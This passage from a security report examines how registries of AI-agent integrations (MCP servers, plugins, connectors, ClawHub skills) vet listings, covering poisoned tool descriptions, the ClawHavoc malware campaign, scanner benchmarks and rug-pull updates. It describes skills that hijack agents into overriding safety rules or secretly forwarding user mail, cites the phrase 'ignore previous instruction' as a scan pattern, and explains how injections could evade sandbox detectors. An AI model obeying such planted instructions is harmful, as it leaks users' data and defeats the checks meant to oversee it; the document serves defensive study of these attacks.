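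Domain names can also change owners. In September 2026 Ox Security, a company that sells software-security tools, reported that some MCP server hostnames were available to buy. A buyer could put a new server at the old address, and any host still configured to use that address would connect to the buyer's server. A domain test at submission wouldn't prevent this, because the original owner did control the domain at that point.

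### What MCPInspect found in the listed servers

Li and Gao also built MCPInspect, a tool that examines a server before a user connects it. It first checks for the ownership problems above. It then downloads the code, scans it with Semgrep, a general-purpose code scanner, and checks whether any flaws are in code that the model can reach by calling a tool. Finally, it searches the tool descriptions for variations on "ignore previous instruction" and for labels that demand attention, such as "important".

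The researchers ran this analysis on the four indexes and flagged 833 servers as having exploitable vulnerabilities. Typically, a tool passed text from the model straight to a function that executes code. They checked 41 of the flagged servers by hand and confirmed vulnerabilities in 37. These are mistakes by careless developers, and they become dangerous when someone else controls what the model sends, perhaps through a poisoned description.

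Only 18 servers had suspicious descriptions. Most were demonstrations that security researchers had published to teach people about the attack. Five others included instructions for the model to use another tool, apparently without malice. For example, one email server's description included an instruction to call a second tool to clear a message from the inbox. If two connected servers offer tools with the same name, such an instruction can trigger the wrong one.

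The study suggests that in mid-2025 crudely poisoned descriptions were rare in these indexes and insecure code was common. MCPInspect could have missed subtler poisoning because it looks for obvious wording, and the most effective attacks in the *MCPTox* experiments read like ordinary rules for using a tool.

The share of vulnerable servers ranged from 1.2% at MCP Store to 4.44% at mcp.so. Li and Gao suggest that MCP Store may vet its entries better, which is doubtful given their other results. MCP Store had the highest share of listings that led to empty repositories (4.25%) and of listings with no introductory documentation (10.11%), and even light vetting should have caught both problems. The empty repositories may also have lowered its share of vulnerable servers, because they contain no code to flag.

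### Reviewing an integration against a policy

OpenAI and Anthropic now have rules against descriptions that steer the model in the ways the ChatGPT plugin study recorded. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* prohibit text that manipulates how the model selects or uses other plugins. A tool can't have a name such as "pick_me" or "best", and its description can't recommend using it beyond what the user asked for or include instructions to call another plugin. Expedia's 2023 claim to all travel questions would be hard to defend under these rules. Anthropic rejects descriptions that interfere with other tools, promote products, contain hidden or encoded instructions, or direct Claude to fetch instructions from somewhere else. Without that last rule, a developer could submit a harmless sentence for review and keep the real instructions on a web page.

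Such rules are harder to enforce than to write. A program can reliably find invisible characters, but deciding whether a description is too broad takes judgement about what users want. Both companies rely heavily on automated scans, and how well those scans work on ordinary language is a separate question.

OpenAI scans a plugin's metadata, skills and tools before the developer can submit it. The developer must make any required fixes first, and OpenAI's review team can consider the remaining findings. For a plugin with a server, the developer also supplies a test account, a video, five requests that the plugin should handle and three that it should decline. Failed test cases are a common reason for rejection. It is less certain how much human review plugins receive, since OpenAI says only that it "may perform automated scans or manual reviews".

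These tests are good at finding broken plugins but much less likely to expose malicious ones, because the plugin's developer writes the test cases and runs the server that answers them. A malicious developer could program the server to behave correctly whenever the reviewer's account logs in.

Anthropic uses two levels of review. It scans each submission automatically and, by default, lists it as a Community connector, which Claude labels as not reviewed in depth. Connectors that seem highly useful may go to reviewers, who test every tool and can award a Verified label. Anthropic says verification "isn't a security audit". The label affects how a connector is presented and some interface features, but a Community connector's tools have the same capabilities and access as those of any other connector the user authorises.

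This approach puts staff time where it may benefit the most people. A connector aimed at a small group, such as one company's employees, could therefore stay at the lower level indefinitely, even though an attacker could use it to get those employees' documents.

OpenAI and Anthropic can't observe whether developers meet many of the requirements in their policies. OpenAI requires developers to collect only the data a task needs and to publish a policy on its use, recipients and retention. Reviewers can see which fields a tool requests and what it returns, but not whether the developer copies the data to another database or sells it, because that happens on the developer's machines. Anthropic's directory terms have developers "represent and warrant" that their software complies with the law and Anthropic's policy, and OpenAI asks for similar attestations. A developer who makes a false statement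 may face legal consequences, but the attestation doesn't prevent the developer from copying or selling the data.

Developers label each tool to show whether it only reads data or can also destroy it. Claude can run tools labelled read-only without asking the user each time, so a deletion tool with that label could run without a confirmation prompt. OpenAI checks the labels against the tools' behaviour and lists mismatches as a common reason for rejection.

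The official Model Context Protocol (MCP) Registry does much less vetting. The MCP project leaves scanning of server code to others, such as the package registries that distribute it. Its maintainers verify names, limit the length and format of entries to discourage spam, and can remove listings manually. In its moderation policy, the project tells anyone using the data to "assume minimal-to-no moderation".

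ClawHub lets people publish freely but now audits what they upload. Its ClawScan system reads a release's instructions, files and declared permissions together. It checks whether the release discloses any powerful capability and needs it for its stated purpose, and does not treat the capability as malicious in itself. For example, a backup skill has good reason to read many files, but a calculator does not. ClawHub adds results from VirusTotal, which scans files with dozens of antivirus products, but only as supporting evidence.

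| Registry | What the registry checks | What it leaves to developers or others |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT directory | Publisher's identity, control of the server's domain, and automated checks of metadata, skills and tools | Handling of data on the developer's server, and the accuracy of policy attestations |
| Anthropic's directory | An automatic policy scan, plus a functional test of each tool for Verified connectors | Proof of domain ownership, handling of data, and legal rights to the software |
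| Official MCP Registry | Control of the account or domain in the server's name | Control of the remote address, and security scanning of code |
| ClawHub | Age of the GitHub account, and audits by ClawScan and VirusTotal | Fixing vulnerabilities, and the decision to grant sensitive access |

### The ClawHavoc campaign

ClawHub had weaker safeguards in early 2026, when attackers uploaded malware to it in a campaign that became known as ClawHavoc. They needed only week-old GitHub accounts to publish. Koi, a security company, examined 2,857 skills and found that 341, about 12%, were malicious.

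Many of the skills directed users to malware presented as software that the skill needed in order to work. Older scams used the same trick, and it suits skills especially well because real ones often need extra software. A user who already trusted the skill would see the request as part of the setup.

The technique also kept the malware out of the registry, since the skill could be an apparently normal instruction file, with the harmful program stored on another site. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, reports that attackers sent Windows users to password-protected programs on outside hosting services. An antivirus scanner generally can't inspect a protected file without the password, but the user could open it by following the instructions.

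Unit 42 also describes a publisher who put the same malicious payload in most of their skills. Each extra listing made it more likely that users would install the payload before anyone noticed it. A separate group of skills, which used different infrastructure, stole the private keys to cryptocurrency accounts.

ClawHub responded by letting signed-in users report skills, and it automatically hides any skill that receives more than three separate reports. It then partnered with VirusTotal to screen published skills, a step that Unit 42 attributes to the discovery of the early campaigns. Antivirus screening helps catch known malicious files, but some skills only tell the user where to download one. To catch those, ClawHub also needs to audit the skill's instructions, which ClawScan now attempts to do.

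A rival with a few accounts could get an honest skill hidden automatically. ClawHub limits each user to 20 active reports and warns that it may take action against people who abuse reporting. The low threshold still seems reasonable for a registry that publishes first and investigates later, if a person promptly reviews the hidden skills.

### Why later counts disagree

Koi's 12% is far higher than the 0.16% of skills in which Liu and colleagues confirmed malicious behaviour. Both can be right.

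Koi examined a fairly small registry that attackers had recently flooded. The 341 malicious skills it found would have made up 1.1% of ClawHub if the registry had grown to 30,000 skills without removing any of them, and Koi would have found none if moderators had deleted them before the count. A rate from one week is therefore weak evidence of the risk of installing a skill several months later.

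Researchers also count different things. Liu and colleagues counted a skill only after running it and observing harmful behaviour, which gives a low but dependable figure. Li and Gao counted 833 servers with exploitable flaws, and nobody has suggested that their developers meant harm. The registries also differ, because attackers had to upload their work to ClawHub, while the two crawled registries Liu and colleagues studied probably took in many skills their developers had never tried to promote.

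Ox Security has also analysed 542,207 components, a much larger collection than any of these. Ox sells tools for finding such problems, so its definition of a flagged component needs as much scrutiny as its total. It separates flagged components that rely on instructions from those that run code during installation. Attackers on npm have long favoured installation scripts, and scanners developed for npm check them closely. A component that instead instructs an agent to download something later may have a clean installation script or none at all.

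Ox also found components whose source has no identifiable owner. If a researcher finds a flaw in one, there may be nobody to report it to, and the registry can't hold anyone to its policy. Such components aren't necessarily malicious, and many useful open-source projects have pseudonymous authors.

### Ratings and downloads as evidence

Most people who browse a registry look at its popular entries first, and registries encourage this. Anthropic ranks connectors by usage. ClawHub uses stars and downloads in its rankings and lists both among the trust signals to examine before installing. OpenAI chooses the plugins on its directory's main pages for usefulness and user satisfaction, and developers can't apply for a place. Users can still find the other plugins by searching or following a direct link.

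Popularity is much weaker evidence that an integration is safe than that it is useful. Having many users makes bugs more likely to be found, but users rate what they can see, such as whether a calendar tool books the right meeting. They may give five stars to a tool that also copies their contacts to a stranger without their knowledge.

Download counts can also be inflated. One person can download the same package many times, and so can an automated system that reinstalls it for every test. A dishonest publisher can run such a system to raise the count. Requiring an account for each rating makes manipulation harder, but week-old accounts are easy to get.

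When someone takes over an abandoned address, the listing may keep the ratings its former owner earned. This makes an established listing worth more to an attacker than a new one.

Rotifer, which makes a scanner for skills, reported that the most downloaded skill on the ClawHub registry disappeared after 311,000 downloads. Rotifer infers that hundreds of thousands of people had installed it before anyone caught the problem. However, download counts don't reliably show how many people installed a skill, and Rotifer benefits from the alarm. Even so, the skill's top ranking was not evidence that it would meet the registry's standards.

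On AI platforms, praise in a tool's description can lead the model to call the tool more often. If the registry ranks by usage, those extra calls could raise the tool's position, which would bring in more users and more calls. App stores don't have this feedback loop. Every connector in Anthropic's directory can also be suggested inside a conversation. No study cited here has measured the loop in a working registry. An operator could weaken it by ranking integrations by how often users choose them by name.

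### Reports and removal

All four registries can remove a listing, but their reasons and the effects of removal differ. OpenAI investigates user reports and may remove any plugin without notice, including one that is inactive or unstable, though developers can appeal. Anthropic continually reviews listed software and may require developers to fix problems to stay in the directory.

The official MCP Registry removes illegal content, malware, spam and servers that don't work. The Model Context Protocol project explains that the maintainers leave up servers with security vulnerabilities because they prefer an open registry and expect other registries to be more selective. Most of the 833 vulnerable servers that Li and Gao found could therefore stay listed. To report a malicious server, a user has to contact the package registry that hosts the code and file a public issue with the project. When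 the registry opened, Model Context Protocol (2025) presented this community flagging as the basis of its moderation.

ClawHub can hide a listing, suspend it during an investigation or act against the publisher's whole account, according to ClawHub's *Moderation and Account Safety*. Acting against the account is useful when one person has spread the same payload across many skills. Reports to ClawHub are for malicious or misleading content. ClawHub does not maintain or repair other people's code, so ordinary security flaws should be reported to the skill's author and may remain if the author has disappeared.

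Removing an integration from a registry stops new users from finding it there, but people who already have it may keep it. Deleting a skill's entry from a website leaves its files on the computers of people who downloaded it. With a remote server, the host stores the address when the user connects and may not check the registry again.

If a provider changes the address in its directory entry, Anthropic keeps existing connections on the old address and displays them as custom connectors. This avoids interrupting users' work when the change is routine, but correcting a dangerous address in the directory would not by itself move existing users away from it. Users can also add a connector by its address whether or not the directory lists it.

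When maintainers delete an entry from the official MCP Registry, they mark it as deleted and usually leave its description available to other software. Other registries that copied the entry may then remove it too, but they don't have to. Keeping the record also lets a company check whether its employees use any servers whose entries were deleted.

A company that runs both the registry and the host can make an integration unavailable in the host as well as remove it from the registry. When a developer withdraws a plugin from OpenAI's directory without a replacement, the plugin becomes unavailable in ChatGPT. Browser makers can similarly disable a malicious extension on users' computers. Open systems usually can't do this because no single organisation controls all the hosts.

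Even a switch of this kind can't undo what malware has already done. Some of the early ClawHub skills that Unit 42 studied set up a scheduled task on the user's computer that kept the attacker's connection alive after the user deleted the skill. Anyone who had installed one needed to clean the computer and replace any passwords or keys the skill could have taken. To help those users, a registry has to tell them directly, which requires a record of who installed the skill.

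### Open publication and curated review

Open registries admit integrations quickly and cover a wide range of them. A developer can publish a connector for an obscure scientific database in an afternoon, even though no large company would have thought it worth reviewing. The official MCP Registry is the most open, on the theory that one shared catalogue can supply many stricter ones. A company might copy the catalogue into a private registry and admit only the servers its security staff have approved. This arrangement depends on having such staff, so an individual who installs directly from the open catalogue has to check the servers alone.

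ClawHavoc showed how much harm attackers can do when they can publish skills faster than anyone can check them. Curated review would probably have stopped many of the 341 skills, since a reviewer who followed the installation instructions would have reached the malware. It would also have delayed every legitimate skill submitted at the same time. OpenAI gives developers no estimate of how long a review will take and refuses requests to speed one up. A slow review can do harm when it delays an update that fixes a vulnerability.

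Curation also gives the registry's owner power over competitors. OpenAI expects plugins to offer something its products don't already do, so a plugin that improves on a built-in feature could have trouble getting listed. OpenAI also bars sales of digital goods and subscriptions, and it won't approve plugins that are mainly unofficial connectors to other companies' services. Anthropic excludes connectors that transfer money and most that generate images, audio or video with AI. A ban on money transfers clearly protects users, and a rule against unofficial connectors makes impersonation harder. User protection is a much weaker reason to exclude plugins that improve on built-in features.

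Registries can use different approaches for different checks. Human review is expensive and slow, but a registry can automatically confirm that a publisher controls a domain and repeat the test every week. The checks that Li and Gao used to find 516 exposed listings didn't require a reviewer or a judgment about a server's quality. An open registry could run them on its whole catalogue, suspend the listings that fail, and still let anyone publish.

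## Code review and automated scanning

A registry can confirm who controls a domain without opening the integration, but checking whether the integration is harmful requires examining its contents. Registries receive too many submissions for people to read them all. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by the security company Snyk that daily submissions to the major skill platforms rose from under 50 to over 500 within weeks.

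Automated scanners do most of the reviewing. They search files for known patterns, use a language model to assess the integration, or run it and record what happens. Many combine these methods. Most published tests cover skills, because a skill arrives as a package of files that a scanner can read in full. With a remote MCP server, an outside scanner can read only the tool descriptions and the server's replies.

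### Searching files for known patterns

A pattern scanner checks an integration's instructions, scripts and configuration files against a list of rules and reports any matches, often with a severity or a score. A simple rule might look for a command that downloads a program and immediately runs it. More elaborate rules parse the code and trace data through it, for instance from a line that reads a password to a line that sends something over the network. Scanning is fast and costs little to run, and a reviewer can see exactly which line triggered a match.

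A match shows only that the text is in the file. The code may never run, or it may be harmless. Liu and colleagues examined false alarms from Cisco's Skill Scanner. A rule for catching code injection had flagged a standard Python function that prepares text searches, because the function's name includes the word "compile". Another rule had flagged sample commands in the documentation as exposed passwords.

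In *SkillsMetric*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) measured which attacks a scanner of this type misses. Their program scores each skill from 0 to 100 using five checks, which cover dangerous commands, unusual byte patterns, the flow of data to the network, odd combinations of code libraries, and differences between what a skill declares and what its code does. They tested it on 2,000 ordinary skills and 266 malicious ones, which they made mostly by inserting attacks into ordinary skills.

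The program caught 26 of the 28 skills that sent private data to an outside server. It caught none of the 11 that damaged the user's computer, for example by deleting project folders, because legitimate clean-up scripts use the same commands. It also caught 5 of the 12 skills with prompt injections, but only because those five contained code that triggered other rules. The injected language had no effect on the score. These groups are small, so the detection rates would probably change with more samples, but the reasons for the failures would not.

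The program flagged 2,414 (1.75%) of the 138,133 real skills the team scored. The highest scores went mostly to legitimate security tools, such as antivirus scanners and programs for testing a company's defences, which have to contain dangerous-looking commands.

### Asking a language model for a verdict

A scanner can also prompt a language model to look for specific problems in the files and return a verdict with evidence. Liu and colleagues had GPT-5.2 check each skill's instructions for hidden directives, attempts to override the user or the system, and wording that pushed the agent towards unsafe actions. A model can recognise an attack in wording that no rule anticipates, and it can compare a skill's stated purpose with the contents of its files.

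The model's verdict is still based only on reading the text, so it does not show that the harmful behaviour would occur. The attacker also writes that text. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *MALSKILLS* that a prompt injection or an innocent-sounding description inside a skill can mislead the scanner's model, as it can the user's agent. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (October 2026) is part of a series that analysed 35,878 submitted skills. VirusTotal provides a scanning service, so it benefits from interest in the problem. Submitted skills are also not a random sample of published ones, so the collection can show how attackers hide instructions but not how often they do so.

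Adding a model to a pattern scanner usually helps it find more malicious skills but also causes more false alarms. Guo and colleagues ran Cisco's scanner with and without a model on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 benign skills. With rules alone, it caught 35.6% of the malicious skills and flagged 384 benign ones. Adding a model raised those figures to 92.7% and 1,465.

### Running the skill with decoy credentials

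In the third method, an agent or a test program runs the skill on a disposable computer stocked with fake passwords and keys, using sample requests that will activate it. Monitoring software logs the files the skill opens, the programs it starts and the addresses it contacts, and raises an alarm if, for example, a fake key is sent to an address that the skill's documentation doesn't mention. Users can isolate a skill in a similar way in everyday use, but here the isolation mainly lets researchers watch the skill safely.

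An alarm of this kind shows that the behaviour happened, which neither of the other methods can do. A log without alarms is much weaker evidence that the skill is safe, because malicious code may wait until a certain date or until it runs on a particular company's computer, or it may detect the test environment and do nothing. The publisher may also change the skill after a clean scan.

The result also depends on the agent. Chen and colleagues had agents run their malicious skills on a computer with decoy credentials. Claude Opus 4.6 leaked the decoy in 1 of 150 runs and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 12 of 236, though the two models can't be ranked fairly because they received different sets of skills. These results show that a malicious skill can often go through such a test without stealing anything because the agent refuses or fails to complete the attack, while another agent on a user's computer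 might complete it.

### From 98,380 skills to 157

Liu and colleagues used all three methods in one search. In January 2026 they collected 25,187 skills from the registry skills.rest and 73,193 from skillsmp.com, then reduced the total in stages.

| Stage | Skills left | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Collected from the two registries | 98,380 | |
| Matched a suspicious pattern | 4,287 | 4.4% |
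| Triggered an alarm when run | 762 | 17.8% |
| Confirmed as malicious by two reviewers | 157 | 20.6% |

The first filter checked for 14 patterns, including collecting passwords, sending data to outside servers, running downloaded code and hiding instructions in invisible text. It applied text rules to the scripts and used GPT-5.2 to judge the instructions.

The researchers then ran the 4,287 candidates in separate containers with fake keys, activating each skill three to five times with different inputs and stopping after 60 seconds. A skill went to human review if it sent a fake key to an outside server, contacted an undocumented address, unpacked hidden code or unexpectedly requested administrator rights.

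Two researchers independently reviewed all 762 skills that did so. They read the logs and the code, compared each skill's behaviour with its documentation, and recorded how certain they were. A skill counted as malicious only if both reviewers considered this at least probable. Most of the 605 unconfirmed skills were legitimate tools with a reason to behave suspiciously, such as password managers and security-testing programs. The registries later removed or delisted all 157 confirmed skills, which supports the classification, although they had seen the researchers' evidence when they decided.

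The researchers sort most of the malicious skills into two types. They call 110 of them data thieves, which download and run outside code and usually collect passwords or keys as well. The 16 agent hijackers contain instructions that override the agent's safety rules or the user's wishes. Eight skills did both, and the other 23 did neither. One email skill instructed the agent to copy every message to the attacker without asking or telling the user. Monitoring software would detect only an email program sending email, so the researchers recommend checking the instructions and the running code separately.

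One publisher produced 85 of the 157 skills, or 54.1%. Each of the 85 impersonated a different brand, and all shared 26 identical lines, including assurances that the user's credentials would never leave the computer. Judging by the paper's counts of which techniques appeared together, at least 75 of the 110 data thieves must have come from this publisher. Much of the contrast between the two types therefore comes from one template, and the paper's percentages are less representative of attackers in general than the number of skills suggests. However, a registry could have found all 85 skills by searching for the repeated lines.

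Some of the other attacks were far harder to spot. One skill was a copy of a legitimate PowerPoint skill, with three lines added to a file of nearly 490 lines. The addition was an instruction for the agent to run a "backup" script, which uploaded the user's file to the attacker. A reviewer could find the added lines in seconds by comparing the file with the original, but would mistake them for a sensible precaution if only the copy were available.

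### What the 99.6% precision figure measures

Precision is the share of a detector's alarms that are correct. Liu and colleagues report 99.6% precision for their pipeline, but the reviewers confirmed only 157 (about 21%) of the 762 skills that triggered an alarm when run.

The two percentages describe different groups of skills. To calculate the higher one, the team tested how well the full pipeline distinguished 150 malicious skills from 150 benign ones. They drew the malicious skills from the 157 that the pipeline had already found, and the benign ones from the 94,093 that had passed the first filter without a match.

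This test was easy because its benign half came entirely from skills with no suspicious patterns, which excluded the password managers and security tools that had caused most of the false alarms. The test also left out malicious skills that the pipeline had missed. The published details don't quite fit the result. The paper reports an average of 0.6 false alarms per round over five rounds, or three in total, and three false alarms against 150 malicious skills would put precision at 98% at most.

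The paper also claims a 90-fold improvement over Cisco's rule-based scanner, but the comparison exaggerates the improvement because the precision it gives for Cisco's scanner must come from a collection in which malicious skills were rare. The paper puts that precision at no more than 1.1%, assuming the scanner caught every malicious skill. On a test set that is half malicious, a scanner that did so would have a precision of at least 50%, even if it flagged every skill.

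This casts little doubt on the 157 confirmed skills, because two people checked each one against its recorded behaviour. But a registry that uses only the automated stages should expect a figure closer to 21% than to 99.6%.

### Malicious skills the search may have missed

The first filter removed 94,093 skills, and the team ran none of them except those it sampled for the test set. Two researchers examined and ran the 150 benign skills in that sample, after replacing 12 on which they disagreed. Even if all 150 were harmless, a sample of that size can't rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, that up to about 2% of the removed skills, or nearly 1,900, are malicious. The real number may be far smaller.

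Wang and colleagues found other reasons to doubt the filter when they ran the published pipeline on their own set of 100 malicious and 100 benign skills. It caught 9 of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 10 of the benign ones. They attribute the poor result mainly to the early rule-based filtering, and add that Liu and colleagues built the pipeline to measure a problem, not as a finished detector. They also tried to repeat the original result but could retrieve only 57 of the 157 malicious skills, and the pipeline detected 6 of those. Some repositories may have changed in the meantime.

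Another 4,130 skills matched a suspicious pattern but were never confirmed as malicious. Liu and colleagues reviewed 413 of them and judged that 1.9% were attacks they had missed and 4.9% were legitimate security tools. The remaining 93.2% contained conditions that the 60-second test had not triggered, and Liu and colleagues call these skills dormant malware in their appendix. If 93.2% of all 4,130 skills were in fact dormant malware, there would be about 3,850 more malicious skills, and the rate would rise from 0.16% to about 4%.

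That seems unlikely. Nobody saw these skills do anything harmful, and ordinary programs also contain code that runs only under certain conditions. However, the review found that a 60-second test did not run most of the suspicious code, so the true rate remains unknown.

### Newer detectors and benchmarks

Guo and colleagues built the MalSkillBench benchmark because the malicious skills found in registries are too alike to test a detector properly. Of the 703 they collected, 81% came from two accounts, and 86.6% mainly delivered ordinary malware. To cover other attacks, they had a language model with its safety training removed write new malicious skills, and tested each one with a real coding agent in a monitored container. They kept 3,214 of these and added 27 samples from the test suites of existing scanners.

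A written attack entered the collection if the monitoring software or a second model confirmed the intended behaviour. A prompt injection also qualified if the agent noticed it and refused, so some of these "verified" attacks had failed against the agent that tested them.

VirusTotal's results depended heavily on the choice of samples. It caught 87.9% of the skills collected from registries but only 21.6% of the full benchmark, so a test on registry samples alone would have ranked it among the best detectors of malicious skills. VirusTotal recognises known malicious files, and most of the registry samples led to one. Among the registry samples, it caught 99.3% of those that delivered malware but only 3 of the 33 that stole credentials.

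VirusTotal also raised only four false alarms on the 4,000 benign skills, but the way those skills were selected probably lowered that number. Guo and colleagues took the most downloaded skills on ClawHub that had passed the platform's security screening, which includes VirusTotal. Skills that VirusTotal wrongly flagged may therefore never have entered the benign set.

The paper concludes that detectors do badly on prompt injection, and most of them did. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, for example, caught 99.2% of attacks in code but 74.8% of prompt injections. The best detector, a scanner published by the software monitoring company Sentry, caught 97.6% of prompt injections when it used a language model, but it also flagged 937 of the 4,000 benign skills. Detection rates mean little without false alarm rates, since one research tool for detecting prompt injections caught every malicious skill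 in the benchmark by flagging all 7,944 skills.

Wang and colleagues designed MALSKILLS to detect attacks spread across several files. In one example, a skill for diagnosing computer problems contains an instruction to prepare a bundle of diagnostic files, a configuration file that adds the user's cloud password to the bundle, and a script that uploads it. Each step could also appear in a legitimate tool. MALSKILLS first extracts the sensitive operations from every file, then links those that handle the same data, and has a model assess the resulting chain.

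Both the rules and the model were necessary. The full detector caught 92 of 100 malicious skills and wrongly flagged 5 of 100 benign ones. Removing the rules that extract operations reduced the number of malicious skills caught to 27, while removing the model's final assessment increased the number of benign skills flagged to 49.

*SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector designed to be small enough to run on a company's own computers, so that private code need not go to an outside service. A compact model first works out a skill's purpose from its instructions and lists the abilities the skill should need. Ordinary analysis programs collect the operations the skill actually contains, and the model then decides whether the purpose justifies them. Removing the step that works out the purpose raised the share of malicious skills missed on one benchmark from 3.9% to 70.8%.

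The table compares the detectors by the share of malicious skills they missed and the share of benign skills they wrongly flagged.

| Detector | Test set | Malicious skills missed | Benign skills flagged | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillsMetric | 266 constructed malicious, 2,000 benign | 38% | about 5% | Chen and colleagues |
| MALSKILLS | 100 real malicious, 100 popular benign | 8% | 5% | Wang and colleagues |
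| Cisco, with a model | The same 200 skills | 4% | 23% | Wang and colleagues |
| Cisco, with a model | MalSkillBench | 7% | 37% | Guo and colleagues |
| Sentry, with a model | MalSkillBench | 2% | 23% | Guo and colleagues |
| AI-Infra-Guard | MalSkillBench | 13% | 16% | Guo and colleagues |
| VirusTotal | MalSkillBench | 78% | 0.1% | Guo and colleagues |
| SKILLLITE | MalSkillBench | 13% | 5% | Ou and colleagues |
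| SKILLLITE | 157 skills from the Liu study, 299 benign | 26% | 5% | Ou and colleagues |

The SkillsMetric false-alarm rate is calculated from the precision and detection rate that the paper reports for a single run. The Cisco figures on the 200 skills leave out a few cases that the scanner rated only as suspicious.

Rows with different test sets can't be used to rank the scanners. By its own figures, SKILLLITE missed twice as many of the real malicious skills as it did on MalSkillBench. Even on the same test set, results change with the model inside the scanner. AI-Infra-Guard flagged 16% of MalSkillBench's benign skills when Guo and colleagues ran it with a commercial model, but 23% when Ou and colleagues ran it with a compact one.

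SkillsMetric, MALSKILLS and SKILLLITE also test their own detectors, and SKILLLITE has authors who worked on two of the benchmarks it uses. An independent comparison would be more convincing, particularly on skills that none of the detectors' developers had seen.

### SkillDetonate

*Cloak and Detonate* (2026), a paper from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, reports that malicious skills passed most scanners once the researchers had disguised the skills' files without changing their behaviour. The paper's detector, SkillDetonate, ignores how the files look. It has an agent run the skill in a sandbox and judges the skill by what crosses the boundary between the programs and the operating system. It examines behaviour because a skill that steals a password still has to read it and send it somewhere, however the attacker words the skill.

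Ordinary monitoring software has trouble connecting the opening of a file to a later upload when an agent is involved. The agent may read a secret from the file, hold it in the model's context, and write it out later in another form. The monitor records both events, but nothing that shows the upload contains the secret. SkillDetonate attaches a marker to sensitive data when the agent reads it and looks for the marker in files, programs, network traffic and the model's context. It raises an alarm if the data moves in a way its rules forbid.

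Some skills also produce new instructions while they run, which a scanner can't read beforehand. SkillDetonate detects these instructions and gives them to the agent in the same session to observe the later stages of the attack.

Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners*, a news report on the study, says the detector caught 87% of real malicious skills. On a synthetic benchmark, which the researchers made by inserting attacks into skills, it caught 97% and wrongly flagged about 2% of harmless skills. Disguising the skills had little effect on either detection rate. Each test takes about two and a half minutes, several times as long as scanning the files.

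The test missed real malicious skills mainly because the agent never carried out the harmful instruction. An attacker could exploit this with a prompt injection that steers the agent away from the harmful step during the test. An instruction that only changes the agent's answers, for instance by favouring one company's products, would probably also go undetected, because no sensitive data would leave the computer and no malicious program would start.

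### How many alarms would be true

The effect of a 2% false-alarm rate depends on what share of the skills in the registry are malicious. Suppose an operator ran SkillDetonate on two registries, one with the share of malicious skills that Liu and colleagues found, and the other with the share in ClawHub's early count, 341 in 2,857.

| | Few malicious skills | Many malicious skills |
|---|---|---|
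| Skills scanned | 98,380 | 2,857 |
| Malicious skills among them | 157 | 341 |
| Malicious skills caught (87%) | 137 | 297 |
| Harmless skills flagged (2%) | 1,964 | 50 |
| Share of alarms that are true | about 6.5% | about 85% |

In the first registry, about 14 of every 15 alarms would be false, even with the same detector. Harmless skills outnumber malicious ones there by more than 600 to one, so even a small error rate on harmless skills produces far more false alarms than true ones. For half the alarms to be true, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless skill in 700.

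The calculation is illustrative, because the rates come from different datasets. The 87% comes from real malicious skills, the 2% from a synthetic benchmark, and the shares of malicious skills from two other studies, one of which gives only a minimum.

A scanner's false-alarm rate on real registries may be quite different from its rate on a benchmark. MALSKILLS wrongly flagged 5% of the benign skills in its test set. At that rate, it would have raised about 7,500 false alarms on the 150,108 skills that Wang and colleagues later collected from seven registries, but it flagged only 620 skills in all. The team judged 400 of these (about 65%) malicious, although the registries had not yet confirmed this. One possible explanation for the lower rate is that the benign skills in the test set were popular ones, which may do more that looks risky than the average skill.

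A scanner can be useful even when most of its alarms are false, if people check them before acting. With 500 submissions a day and the lower rate of malicious skills, SkillDetonate would need about 21 hours of computer time a day and produce around ten false alarms, with a true one on most days. A small team could review those. Automatically blocking every flagged skill would be a poor policy, because nearly all of the blocked skills would come from honest developers.

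### Why intent is hard to read from language

False alarms and missed attacks often both occur because legitimate and malicious skills can contain the same sentence. An instruction to install a helper program before continuing is normal in a video converter but makes little sense in a calculator. Of the 703 malicious skills that Guo and colleagues collected from registries, 607 used a fake requirement of this kind, a trick also used in the ClawHavoc campaign. A rule based on the sentence alone would either block many useful skills or admit most of the attacks.

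Instructions about the agent's behaviour are just as ambiguous. Legitimate skills often give the agent a role, a tone or a fixed format for its answers, and attackers use the same sort of instruction to slip biased content into those answers. AI-Infra-Guard detected only 35.8% of these attacks.

The results from SKILLLITE suggest that knowing the skill's purpose helps, but the publisher writes the statement of purpose too. An attacker who wants the user's cloud password can describe the skill as a tool for diagnosing cloud problems, which gives it a plausible reason to read the password. Ou and colleagues found that the malicious skills their detector missed were mainly ones whose behaviour seemed to fit the declared purpose.

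Whether a skill is malicious sometimes depends on facts outside its package. Suppose an email skill contains an instruction to send a blind copy of every message to a certain address. If the address belongs to the user's employer, which has to keep records, the instruction may be a legal requirement, but if it belongs to a stranger, the skill is stealing the user's mail. Even a perfect scan of the files couldn't distinguish these cases, because the answer depends on who owns the address and whether the user agreed to the copying.

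## Changes after approval: updates, remote content and version pinning

A review covers an integration as it was on the day of the review. Developers later fix bugs, add tools and move to new servers, and most users want them to. An attacker can exploit this by publishing a harmless integration, waiting until people have approved it and then making it harmful, which security researchers call a rug pull. Defending against rug pulls requires detecting changes and deciding which ones need a new review.

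### What can change, and what the host can see

Four parts of an integration can change independently, and the host can see some of them much better than others.

| Part | How it changes | What the host can see |
|---|---|---|
| Tool description | The server sends different text the next time the host asks for its tools. | All of the new text. To notice the change, the host must have kept the old text or its hash. |
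| Local code | An update replaces a program or script on the user's computer. | The new files, if the host checks them. |
| Dependencies | The installer picks newer versions of the packages that the local code uses. | The installed packages, if the host compares the whole list. The integration's own version number may stay the same. |
| Remote content | An operator changes the program on a remote server, or the web page a skill links to. | Only the server's replies, or the page as the agent receives it. |

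Descriptions are the easiest to monitor because the host has to receive the full text before the model can read it. A host that kept no copy of the approved text will pass the new text to the model without detecting the change.

Local code can also be checked for changes, but the usual way of starting an MCP server makes them easy to miss. The host's settings often hold a single command that downloads the server and starts it. If the command doesn't specify a version, it may fetch a newer release next time, even though the settings haven't changed. The tool's name, description and parameters can stay the same too, so comparing descriptions wouldn't reveal the change. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (Kan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that seven agent frameworks let a tool keep its earlier permissions after its code changed. A user's standing approval may therefore cover code written after the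 approval was given.

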